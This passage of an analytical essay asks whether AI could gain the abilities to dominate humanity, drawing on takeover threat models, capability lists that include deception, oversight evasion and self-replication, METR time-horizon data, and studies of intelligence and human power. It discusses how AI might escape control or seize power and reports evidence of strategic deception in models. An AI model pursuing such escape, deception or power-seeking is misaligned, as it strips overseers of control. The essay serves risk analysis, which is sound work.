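# Whether the intelligence needed to dominate humans extends what current AI does well

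## What is being assumed, and what would domination require?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, solve olympiad mathematics problems and carry out hours of research work with little help. Some researchers argue that more capable successors could take control of the future away from humanity. Their argument assumes that these systems would be able to overpower people who resist. Supporters of the *continuity view* think the abilities needed for this will come from further growth of those current AI systems already show. Supporters of the *difference view* think at least one of the necessary abilities, such as long-range strategy or political skill, is of another kind and will not come from that growth. A third group doubts that intelligence would decide the outcome and points to the importance of money, position and allies. Whether an AI system would want to dominate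 anyone is a separate question.

### Where the assumption sits

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, set out the argument for existential risk in three steps before listing the holes she saw in it. First, if people build superhuman AI systems, those systems are likely to be goal-directed, meaning that they steer toward particular outcomes. Second, those outcomes will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe, because people find it hard to specify good goals and harder to instil them. Third, such systems, at the scale one should expect, could take control of the future from humans.

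Only that last step is about ability. Grace describes two ways it could happen. Superhuman AI might destroy humanity quickly by being extraordinarily good at designing technology and scheming, perhaps after a cycle of self-improvement. Or AI systems might gradually gather power and resources, because far greater intelligence makes both easier for them to get than for humans.

Both routes rely on the word "superhuman", which doesn't specify the task or the people being compared. Grace points out that the rival is a human with the best available tools. An AI agent that made pictures would have far outperformed an artist in 2015, but perhaps not an artist in late 2022 with an image generator. Comparing AI with unaided people therefore overstates the advantage it would have in a struggle. The task matters too, because a system could surpass every living mathematician at mathematics and still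 be hopeless at splitting a hostile coalition. The two views disagree about how to get from the first ability to the second.

*Domination* here means lasting control over humanity's future that humans cannot reverse, whether AI systems seize it or people hand it over. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define a similar idea, permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way of regaining it. People might still survive and prosper. Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegation alone does not count as disempowerment, since people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

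"Loss of control" is a weaker notion than domination, and much of the evidence concerns it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A program that copied itself around the internet faster than anyone could delete it would meet this definition, even if it governed nothing. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a still weaker definition, under which control is lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Evidence that AI could escape control is therefore at most evidence for an early stage of a seizure of power.

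A *capability* is what a system can do on a given kind of task when it tries. *Power* is the ability to change the world as one wishes, and it depends on resources, position and allies as well as on capability. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar distinction by including access, persistence and weak safeguards alongside capability in their conditions for an autonomous AI catastrophe. "Intelligence" is the hardest of these terms to define. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities by scientists from 13 countries, defines it as the ability to accomplish goals. By that definition, any system that dominated humanity would trivially have been intelligent enough to do so, so the question is substantive only if it is about particular capabilities.

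### Three claims that share a name

People who hold the continuity view may mean any of three things.

The *sufficiency claim* is that AI could dominate humans with only the abilities that present systems already show, raised to a high enough level. The *training claim* is that if domination requires anything else, the methods developers now use will produce that too. The *inventory claim* is that present systems already have every ability domination requires, at least in rudimentary form.

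A security specialist could accept sufficiency but reject the training claim. She might think that a system far better than today's at breaking into computers and designing weapons would need no talent for politics to dominate humans, but expect present methods to stall well short of that level because developers will run out of problems whose answers they can check.

A machine-learning engineer could believe that current training methods can produce the abilities needed to dominate humans, but deny that current models already have some form of all of them. For example, he might see nothing in current models that resembles the way an employee learns from months on the job. He might still expect reinforcement learning on longer tasks to add this ability, because it has added others before, such as working through a problem at length before answering.

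Finally, a historian could accept the inventory claim but reject sufficiency. She might say that AI already has planning, persuasion, deceit and technical skill in rudimentary form, but that improving each brings diminishing returns. Grace calls the room for improvement above human performance *headroom*, and it varies enormously between tasks. No machine can beat a competent adult at tic-tac-toe. Chaos limits weather forecasting, so AI probably cannot forecast much further ahead than people already do. In contests, any edge over the opponent helps, but the opponent can also invest in improving and reverse the gains. Grace guesses that plenty of headroom remains in the domains that matter, though she regards the question as open.

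The historian thinks that power is decisive. She rejects the strongest form of the continuity view, but she does not hold the difference view either, because she does not believe that any ability is missing. The engineer may well hold the difference view, since he thinks that something different in kind has yet to appear, and he could be as worried about domination as the security specialist. A laboratory demonstration of crude deception supports the inventory claim but does little to support or weaken the other two claims.

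### Which abilities have people proposed?

The best-known list of the abilities domination would require comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Superintelligence* (2014) names six "cognitive superpowers": intelligence amplification (making AI systems, including the AI itself, smarter), strategizing (planning toward distant goals and overcoming intelligent opposition), social manipulation, hacking, technology research, and economic productivity. Bostrom had in mind a contest with a whole civilisation, so the list covers what a newcomer would need to gain wealth, weapons and influence.

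The table of capabilities that Bengio, Clare and colleagues give in the Safety Report starts from a different place, the developer's own building. It has seven entries:

- agentic capabilities, meaning the capacity to act autonomously, make and execute plans, delegate, use tools, and reach short-term and long-term goals despite obstacles;
- deception, or behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others;
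- theory of mind, which means working out what people believe and want, and how they are likely to reason;
- situational awareness, meaning that a system can draw on facts about itself and its setting, such as whether it is undergoing a test;
- oversight evasion;
- persuasion;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to create or maintain copies or variants of itself.

The Safety Report calls this list non-exhaustive and says that experts do not agree on what combination or level of capabilities would be required. Nearly everything on the list helps a system escape its overseers. The list omits technology research and economic productivity, and hacking appears only in the surrounding text, as a way to deter people who try to regain control. A system could have all seven capabilities at a modest level and escape without gaining any power over people. But a system that people had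 given authority, or one that ran in millions of copies, might need little from either list.

The difference view often depends on how training works, so it is more useful here to group the abilities on both lists by whether they involve checkable tasks. A task is *checkable* if someone can judge its result soon and with little effort, as with a proof or a program that comes with tests. Neither Bostrom nor the Safety Report sorts the abilities this way, and the boundaries are rough.

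| When success shows | Abilities | What a check looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Soon and cheaply | Hacking; autonomous replication; situational awareness | The intruder gets in or fails; the copy runs or crashes; the tester knows whether it was a test |
| Soon for small pieces, late for the whole | Intelligence amplification; technology research; economic productivity; theory of mind; persuasion and social manipulation; deception; oversight evasion | A test score, one sale or one changed opinion arrives quickly; a fruitful field of research, a loyal following or a lie that holds for years does not |
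| Late, and perhaps only once | Strategizing; the long-term part of agentic capabilities | The plan works or fails after years, against opponents who adapt, and nobody can rerun it |

### How developers train current models

Developers build a current model in two main stages. In the first, the model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every word fragment that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's numerical parameters to raise the probability of the fragment that did come next. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any kind of text. To do that well, it needs to have learned a good deal about the subjects of the text, including military history and office politics.

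In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to high scores. The grader may be a person, another model or a program. A program is the cheapest, and it can run tests on code or compare a number with the known answer millions of times. Developers also let models use more computation on intermediate steps before giving a final answer. According to the Safety Report, this brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

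Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because a machine can check solutions there. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to appear, as in choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. This gives the difference view a mechanism but doesn't establish it, because the first stage of training needs no grader and a model may carry skills from graded work over to ungraded work, though how far is an empirical question.

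### What the models do best

AI systems get their strongest results on tasks where answers can be graded. The Safety Report records that leading systems reached gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, a result now more than a year old. But somebody else chose those problems and knew they had solutions, so the result is limited evidence about what domination would require.

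In cyber tasks the jump came later and was abrupt. The Singapore Consensus reports that new models raised the number of real-world vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. It singles out Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for its offensive skill. Anthropic had already described in detail a largely automated set of attacks that people carried out with its model in 2025. Hacking is also on Bostrom's list, so ordinary growth of present methods has brought AI a long way on one proposed requirement for domination. However, finding a flaw is the easiest part of hacking to check. Keeping access to a network for a year while its owners try to evict the intruder is a different test, and defenders can use the same models to find and patch the flaws first.

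TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* summarises figures OpenAI has published on software and research work inside the company. Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that agents finished without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The share varied widely by type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. OpenAI reports that agents are still weak at research judgement and planning experiments.

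There is now some direct evidence of intelligence amplification, too. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in the research, but called that number very uncertain. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the same report, Zvi takes it as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year off on a naive extrapolation. There are reasons for more caution. METR acknowledges that the index behind its estimate measures easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic's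 staff told METR that they use the models mainly as assistants. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders have to take the conclusion largely on trust.

Alongside these successes, AI agents fail at tasks that look elementary. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* reports that the leading agents failed more than a third of attempts on ShellBench, a test of everyday errands in an environment of emails, calendars and receipts. In three identical runs, the top scorer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the tasks. In one task, the agents failed 79.5% of the time to notice that someone had to collect a child from school. Researchers call this profile "jagged" because one system is far above humans at some tasks and below them at similar ones. A system could be dangerous without being good at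 errands, but a long campaign to dominate humans would involve a great many of them.

### Time horizons

The most cited measure of progress is METR's *time horizon*: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of success against length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps the running tally. The curve has the form

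$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a human needs, $h$ is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

$h$ has grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy Lee (2026), puts it at about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. On 20 November 2026, METR published a new suite with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in *The Information* that GPT-6 Astra now manages tasks of about a human work week, and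 that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

These estimates are noisy. Lee notes that METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving little basis for an upper bound. The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

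The success rate matters even more, because a failed takeover attempt warns the defenders and gives them a reason to act. An attacker who gets few tries therefore has to care about the time horizon at high success rates. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% bar doesn't measure reliability, and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. For Opus 4.6, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists time horizons of about 12 hours at 50% success and about 70 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply a $\beta$ of about 0.6. If the same curve held at higher success rates, which no one has tested, the 95% horizon would be about five minutes.

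*Against the METR graph*, by Nathan Witkin, quotes METR's own account of how its tasks differ from real work. A program scores every task, and none involves other autonomous agents, either partners or rivals. Few tasks require careful use of a scarce resource, and mistakes carry a penalty in few of them. Domination would involve rivals who respond, scarce resources, and mistakes that end the attempt, and no program would score it. Time horizons were never meant to measure *strategic competence*, the skill of reaching distant goals while other agents respond and resist, so a horizon of a week does not show that a model could outwit anybody for a week.

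The new METR suite includes tasks that come closer to the harder cases, and the models do worse on them. Newsroom America reports that when the models were asked to design new evaluations of AI systems, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and that they were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Two tasks are weak evidence for a general conclusion about judgement, but the results are in the direction the difference view would predict.

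Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark with work inside the companies. He finds that models reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustment for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools, sixteen minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of that gap arises because METR measures tasks by the time a generally skilled programmer would take, and a specialist in the codebase may be up to ten times faster. If the gap stayed at 33 times, it would equal only about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the current pace. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This is compatible with the rise in OpenAI's success on long tasks, since agents'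 ability to sometimes complete a day's work may be improving faster than their ability to consistently complete fifteen-minute tasks.

### Are current capabilities enough?

The nearest thing to an expert consensus is that current AI systems are not capable enough to dominate humans. The Singapore Consensus said in July 2026 that evidence for control-undermining capabilities was growing, "but current capabilities remain insufficient to allow a loss of control". Domination by seizure requires more than loss of control, so the same judgement applies to it.

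For this sentence they cite the Safety Report, which came out in February 2026 and rests largely on tests of earlier models. Its figure on self-replication, for instance, covers Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, both long since superseded. The Safety Report gives several reasons for its verdict. Agents lost track of their progress on longer tasks; models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power; and no system could use the relevant abilities in combination, in sequence, over long periods and in the real world. The first reason has weakened, because the Safety Report put the doubling time of task length at seven months and the latest figure is about half that. The newer measurements provide much less evidence about whether systems can combine the abilities, which the Safety Report judged to be beyond the systems of the time.

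In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues rated how well 19 empirical studies measured what they claimed to measure. They considered eight properties that threat models treat as necessary for loss of control. Some of these, such as self-preservation, concern what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. Overall, they found that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments. The two studies of autonomous replication had conflicting results. The evidence for situational awareness was slightly negative on balance, because the study with the soundest method found evidence against it and the two positive studies could not separate a model's knowledge of itself from memorised text.

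None of the 19 studies scored high on whether its results would carry over to real deployment, and all of them covered models from mid-2025 or earlier. Newer studies can cover newer models, but Uuk and colleagues point out that studies of the most dangerous abilities may never score high on realism, because no responsible laboratory will release a model onto a real cloud provider to test whether it can persist there.

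## Did intelligence make humans dominant, and does it bring individuals power?

People cannot run an experiment on a struggle between AI and humanity, so they reason from past struggles. Humans decide the fate of chimpanzees, and the usual explanation, that humans are more intelligent, makes intelligence look decisive. But the most intelligent people are mostly not the ones in charge of human societies, so among individuals intelligence looks like a modest advantage.

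### The gap between humans and chimpanzees

Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor about six million years ago, and human brains are now roughly three times the size of a great ape's. Humans have since travelled to the Moon. Chimpanzees now survive only where humans leave them space to live, and no chimpanzee could have planned a way to avoid this. The argument is that if a somewhat better brain gave humans that much control, a system that surpassed humans by a similar margin could take control from them.

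*Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* defends a careful version of this. It is a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. They agree with their critics that intelligence isn't a single quantity, and that more of it may not always bring more power. But they reply that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and humans still far surpassed chimpanzees, so these complications are no reason to expect AI to stall near the human level. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI can't surpass humans because intelligence has many parts, but it leaves open whether intelligence put humans ahead.

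The comparison is also a sample of one. The forum essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, whose author claims no expertise, looks at other pairs of species and finds no pattern. Chimpanzees are smarter than leopards, yet leopards kill them, and chimpanzees don't reshape the forest to suit themselves. Grace notes that elephants have in no sense won over gnats. If power rose steadily with intelligence, smarter animals would dominate less intelligent ones throughout nature. They don't, so humans probably crossed a threshold that no other species has crossed. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe the gap as qualitative. The dispute is about what the threshold was and whether there is another above it.

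### Individual brains or accumulated culture?

Grace thinks the threshold had little to do with how clever any one person is. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, a person of average intelligence in present-day America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. A genius alive today lives much as Bob does. Most of what Bob enjoys came from the intelligence of the many people who lived between Alice and him, who shared and accumulated their discoveries. Bob also belongs to a far larger network of cooperation, with banks and instant messages, while Alice had only occasional meetings of tribes.

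The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has developed this idea into a theory of human evolution, partly with Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, and the philosopher Levy (2016) applies it to AI in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*. Children copy the people around them, often without knowing why a practice works. Someone occasionally stumbles on an improvement, others copy it, and after many generations the group has tools and techniques that none of its members could have invented alone. Henrich adds that culture also affects genetic evolution, according to a commenter on the chimpanzee essay who summarises his book *The Secret of Our Success*. Cooking and grinding made food easier to digest, so humans could evolve smaller stomachs and bigger brains. Bigger brains made them better at learning from others, which led to more culture.

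Failed expeditions provide some of the evidence. In 1846 two British ships became stuck in the ice at King William Island in the Arctic. The crews were well equipped, their commander was on his fourth Arctic trip, and the Netsilik Inuit considered the island rich in resources, but everyone on the expedition died. About fifty years later Roald Amundsen survived two winters there because the Netsilik taught him how. In Australia in 1861, members of the Burke and Wills expedition saw Aboriginal people grind nardoo seeds into a powder and mix it with water. They copied this but missed the earlier step of roasting the seed cases. Their version filled their stomachs but deprived them of vitamin B, which probably hastened their deaths.

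These stories show that ordinary human intelligence is a poor substitute for inherited knowledge when time is short. They can't show what a much greater intelligence would have worked out on that island, and Levy concedes that machines might succeed by intelligence alone. The psychologist Steven Pinker offers a rival account of human success, in which humans spread across the planet because their general intelligence lets them solve problems their ancestors never met. A better test of the two accounts would compare humans and apes on many tasks, before schooling has had much effect.

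### Testing children against apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, compared young children with apes. They reasoned that if humans simply have more general intelligence, children should beat apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. If humans instead have a special talent for learning from one another, there should be an age at which children are already far ahead on social tasks but level with apes on physical ones.

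They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in African and Indonesian sanctuaries and had grown up in close contact with people. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. The physical tasks included following a reward as its hiding place moved, judging which of two amounts was larger, and pulling in a reward with a stick. The social tasks included copying a solution someone had demonstrated, following another's gaze, and working out what a person had tried and failed to do.

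| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick as a tool | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Judging which tools would work | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Understanding a failed intention | 85% | 59% | 56% |

The results are close to what the cultural account predicts. The children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks overall and scored twice as high on social ones. The gap was by far the largest in copying a demonstration.

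This evidence has several limitations. Participants could score by guessing on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, and guessing makes scores more alike, so some real differences in physical reasoning may not have shown up. The children also did better than the apes on three of the four tasks about causes. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctive human ability might therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as one example. The children were also only two and a half, with most of their development ahead of them, while the chimpanzees averaged ten years old. Human adults are far better than chimpanzees at physical reasoning too. Herrmann and colleagues attribute that to what children later absorb from their culture, but a test at a single age can't separate the effect of culture from that of a maturing brain.

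Even if taken at face value, the result doesn't fully support Grace, because copying a demonstration is itself an ability of the individual brain. Alice and Bob differ in their culture, but there is no chimpanzee Bob because chimpanzees living among humans don't absorb what humans know. Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore accept everything Henrich says about culture and still maintain that a difference between individual brains made culture possible.

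The result is a better precedent for the difference view. Apes were already as good as small children at handling objects and quantities, but on Henrich's account no amount of improvement in those skills would have produced a civilisation. That required a strong ability to copy others, at which apes are weak. But chimpanzees do copy a little, about one time in ten on these tasks, and some wild groups pass on habits of their own. So we could equally describe the human breakthrough as the growth of an ability that apes had in rudimentary form, which is how the continuity view expects AI to progress.

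### Do the most intelligent people hold the most power?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who then headed AI research at Meta, disputed the link between intelligence and dominance on Twitter. He wrote that even among humans, the smartest do not dominate the rest. Politicians and business leaders often have staff smarter than they are but still make the decisions. LeCun added that the smartest people are not the ones who want to dominate, though this claim about motives is harder to test than the one about ability.

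The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract concepts, physicists should be running the world, but they aren't. Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you.

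Sweden has unusually good data on whether intelligence brings individuals power. For decades its army tested nearly every man at about 18, and researchers can link the results to what those men did later. The cognitive test covers inductive reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical comprehension, and is scored from 1 to 9. The men took it long before any of them rose to power, so success can't have improved their scores. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) matched the results for men born between 1951 and 1980 to records of everyone who ran for municipal or national office from 1982 to 2010. *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, reproduces the average scores by occupation.

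| Occupation (men only) | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, thousand kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Medical doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

LeCun is right that the people at the top are not the smartest. On the army's test, the average doctor scores half a standard deviation above the average member of parliament. The average doctor also outscores the average head of a large firm, but earns a third as much. Barak and Edelman observe that the jobs with the longest horizons, setting strategy for a company or a country, have lower scores and higher pay, and they take this as a sign that intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-term strategy.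 But medical schools choose students largely by academic results, which resemble the army's test, while voters and boards don't choose leaders that way. The scores may reflect how each profession selects its members more than what each job demands.

Intelligence is still relevant to power. Dal Bó and colleagues found that ability rises at every step of a political career, from failed candidates to council members, mayors, and members of parliament. Politicians also score higher on ability than their own brothers, so family privilege doesn't explain the pattern.

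Among business leaders, other qualities matter more than intelligence. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2015) examined 1.3 million Swedish men, of whom 26,000 ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company, one with at least 10 billion kronor in assets, was in the top 17% for cognitive ability. He was in the top 5% on a combination of cognitive ability, height and a psychologist's rating of qualities such as initiative, persistence and emotional stability. That rating was a better predictor of who became a chief executive than the cognitive test was. Men in management who had a better combination than the median large-company chief executive, but never got such a job in those seven years, outnumbered large-company chief executives by more than a hundred to one.

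In the United States, by contrast, Jonathan Wai estimated that 38.6% of Fortune 500 chief executives attended a college whose entrance scores probably put them in the top 1% of ability. Attending a selective college measures ability much less directly than a test score does, since money and connections also help people get in. Adams and colleagues doubt that the Swedish pattern is unique to Sweden.

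### How strong is the link? A worked example

An average of 0.85 standard deviations sounds fairly high, but top jobs are so scarce that even a weak link with intelligence would produce it. Suppose that 1 man in 1,000 gets such a job, and that those who do are the men with the highest values on some index. The index adds up everything that helps, including ambition, charm, family and luck. Let $r$ be its correlation with the test score, and suppose that the two follow a joint bell curve. The average test score of the selected men, in standard deviations above the mean, is then

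$$\bar{T} = r \cdot \frac{\varphi(z)}{q}$$

where $q$ is the share of men selected (0.001), $z$ is the cutoff on the index that leaves this share above it (3.09), and $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at the cutoff. The fraction comes to 3.37. If the jobs simply went to the men with the best test scores, $r$ would be 1 and the group would average 3.37. Since the observed average is 0.85, $r$ is about 0.25. In other words, the test score accounts for only about 6% of the variation in whatever gets men to the top.

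The figure of 1 in 1,000 is illustrative, but $r$ doesn't depend on it much. With 1 in 100, $r$ would be 0.32, and with 1 in 10,000 it would be 0.21. For comparison, doctors make up roughly 1 in 140 of the men in Adams and colleagues' data, and their average of 1.2 implies an $r$ of about 0.43.

A rough check supports the bell-curve assumption. With an $r$ of 0.25, it implies that men in the top 4% on the test should be a little over four times as likely as average to get a top job. Adams and colleagues report that 17% of large-company chief executives came from that top 4%, about four times their share of the population.

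### What carries over to AI

These studies include only humans, and the differences between humans might be too small to reveal what intelligence can do. In the worked example, with an $r$ of 0.25, a man two standard deviations above the mean has about a 1 in 270 chance of reaching the top, compared with 1 in 1,000 for men in general. If the same relationship continued to ten standard deviations, far beyond any human, the chance would be 27%. So a link that looks almost negligible among conscripts is compatible with a very large advantage for something well outside the human range.

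Nobody knows whether the relationship continues. The army gave the top 4% of men the same score, so the Swedish data can't even show whether the relationship holds within that group.

Grace disputes that the range of human ability is narrow. In chess, about 2,000 rating points separate the best human players from the worst, while somewhere between 400 and 2,800 separate amateurs from someone who moves at random. She argues that if people differ this much at chess, they may differ enough in other abilities for the effect on power to be visible. But machines can also go far beyond the human range at chess. Barak and Edelman point out that even the best players can no longer give an ordinary laptop a meaningful game. Results in chess depend only on skill at chess, whereas a person skilled at politics may never get the chance to compete, so neither observation is much evidence about politics.

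Intelligent people's preferences also complicate the comparison. Many who could run a company would rather practise medicine or prove theorems. According to research that Dal Bó and colleagues cite, Swedes go into politics mainly because they care about policy or enjoy the company of others who do. The $r$ of 0.25 therefore reflects both how much intelligence helps people rise and how many intelligent people try. Suppose that only 1 man in 20 seriously wants to run a large firm, and that this desire is unrelated to intelligence. The 1 in 1,000 who succeed are then 1 in 50 of those who try, and the same calculation gives an $r$ of 0.35. The higher figure would be the better guide for an AI system that was trying to gain power, though most of the outcome would still depend on other things.

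AI differs most from Alice in the Stone Age in its access to culture. A language model learns from a large part of what humanity has written, far more than any person could read. Grace objects to the chimpanzee argument but doesn't conclude that AI would be weak, because she expects AI systems to be better than humans at using this knowledge and at coordinating with one another. One commenter on the chimpanzee essay suggests that current models owe much of their ability to this written record, since it isn't obvious that anyone with the same computers and code in 1950, but no internet to learn from, could have trained a model to do very much.

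Some human knowledge isn't written down. People learn habits by living with others, and a factory embodies discoveries that even its owner couldn't write out. Grace thinks AI systems could learn these things too, if people gave them the same opportunities humans have. Levy argues that a snapshot of human culture would soon go out of date in a changing world, so AI systems would also need to add knowledge of their own. He sees nothing to prevent machines from developing their own cumulative culture. However, he expects their innovations to spread to humans, as innovations have often spread between rival groups, which would help humans keep up.

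If culture is the source of human power, AI would have to match a society rather than a person. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists of the century, working on it. An AI system twice as smart as von Neumann would not get technology twice as good as everyone else's. Patel similarly contrasts Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, with Britain, which had many people like him and built an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete human ones in the ordinary way, and doubts that a single AI will outthink everybody.

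A commenter replies to Patel that thousands of copies of one model, working toward the same goals, would already be a collective. Copies could divide up work and pass on what they learned. But Levy attributes much of the strength of human culture to disagreement, because people are better at finding flaws in other people's theories than in their own, so a divided community corrects errors that its individual members would miss. Copies of one model would tend to share blind spots. They might get around this by simulating different points of view, as Levy acknowledges, or by working with models trained by other developers.

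## Why might more of the same abilities be enough?

The rise of humans could support either view, so supporters of the continuity view also make arguments about what intelligence is and how skills spread. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineering and politics call for the same kind of mental work. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that skills learned on one set of tasks carry over to very different ones. If they are right, AI systems that improve at some things should improve at nearly everything, and researchers can partly check this with test scores.

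### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares give their account of intelligence in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another page on the website for their book. Applied to domination, the argument runs as follows:

1. Intelligence is whatever does two kinds of work: predicting what will happen, and steering toward a chosen outcome. The machinery inside doesn't matter, just as a rocket engine and a hamster wheel are both engines.
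2. Prediction has an objective standard. There is only one reality to predict, so systems that get better at it converge on the same answers, whatever their design.
3. Steering means finding actions that lead to the outcome. It includes planning, design and getting around obstacles.
4. This search works alike in engineering and in politics. A rival is one more part of the world to predict.
5. AI systems that become far better at predicting and steering will therefore become better at politics too, and eventually better than the people who resist them.

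The objective standard comes from mathematics. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the sky will be blue. If her reward is the probability she announced for whatever then happens, it pays her to exaggerate. Announcing 100% earns 0.8 on average, while announcing her real belief earns only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If her reward is instead the logarithm of that probability, announcing $q$ for blue earns on average

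$$0.8 \ln q + 0.2 \ln(1-q)$$

which is highest at $q = 0.8$, so she does best by being honest. Developers use the same rule in the first stage of training, when a model assigns probabilities to the next word fragment.

However, no rule can score a forecast until the outcome is known, which takes a day for tomorrow's weather but may take twenty years for a forecast that an alliance will last that long. Training on history books gives a model practice at predicting how thousands of past alliances ended, but the practice is imperfect because the historians already knew the endings when they chose which details to include.

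The argument depends most on the claim that the search works the same way in engineering and politics. This is hard to deny in the abstract, but tasks with the same form can require different skills. Yudkowsky and Soares's example of steering is Stockfish, a program that plays chess better than any human and can do nothing else. One of their examples of prediction is the stock market, which is good at pricing companies and useless at most other things. Defining intelligence as prediction and steering leaves open whether a system that can do both in circuit design can also do them in parliamentary politics.

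They also cite the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Roughly, anything that pursues some outcomes over others must either waste resources or act as if it had probabilistic beliefs and a *utility function*, a scale of how much it values each outcome. The theorem is only about whether an agent's choices are consistent and doesn't measure how hard good choices are to find. They may be much harder to find in politics, where rivals adapt and nobody can rerun a failed campaign.

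Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* discusses the related objection that possibilities in a complex world multiply so fast that extra intelligence eventually brings little benefit. Sotala accepts that such limits exist but replies that humans may be nowhere near them.

A supporter of the continuity view can also answer that a single language model, unlike Stockfish, learns from both engineering manuals and political memoirs, so whatever helps it with one may also help with the other. Ngo's argument is about how often this happens in practice.

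### Skills that carry over

Ngo's argument also has five steps:

1. A system can become good at a task by training on that task, or by generalising from experience with other tasks.
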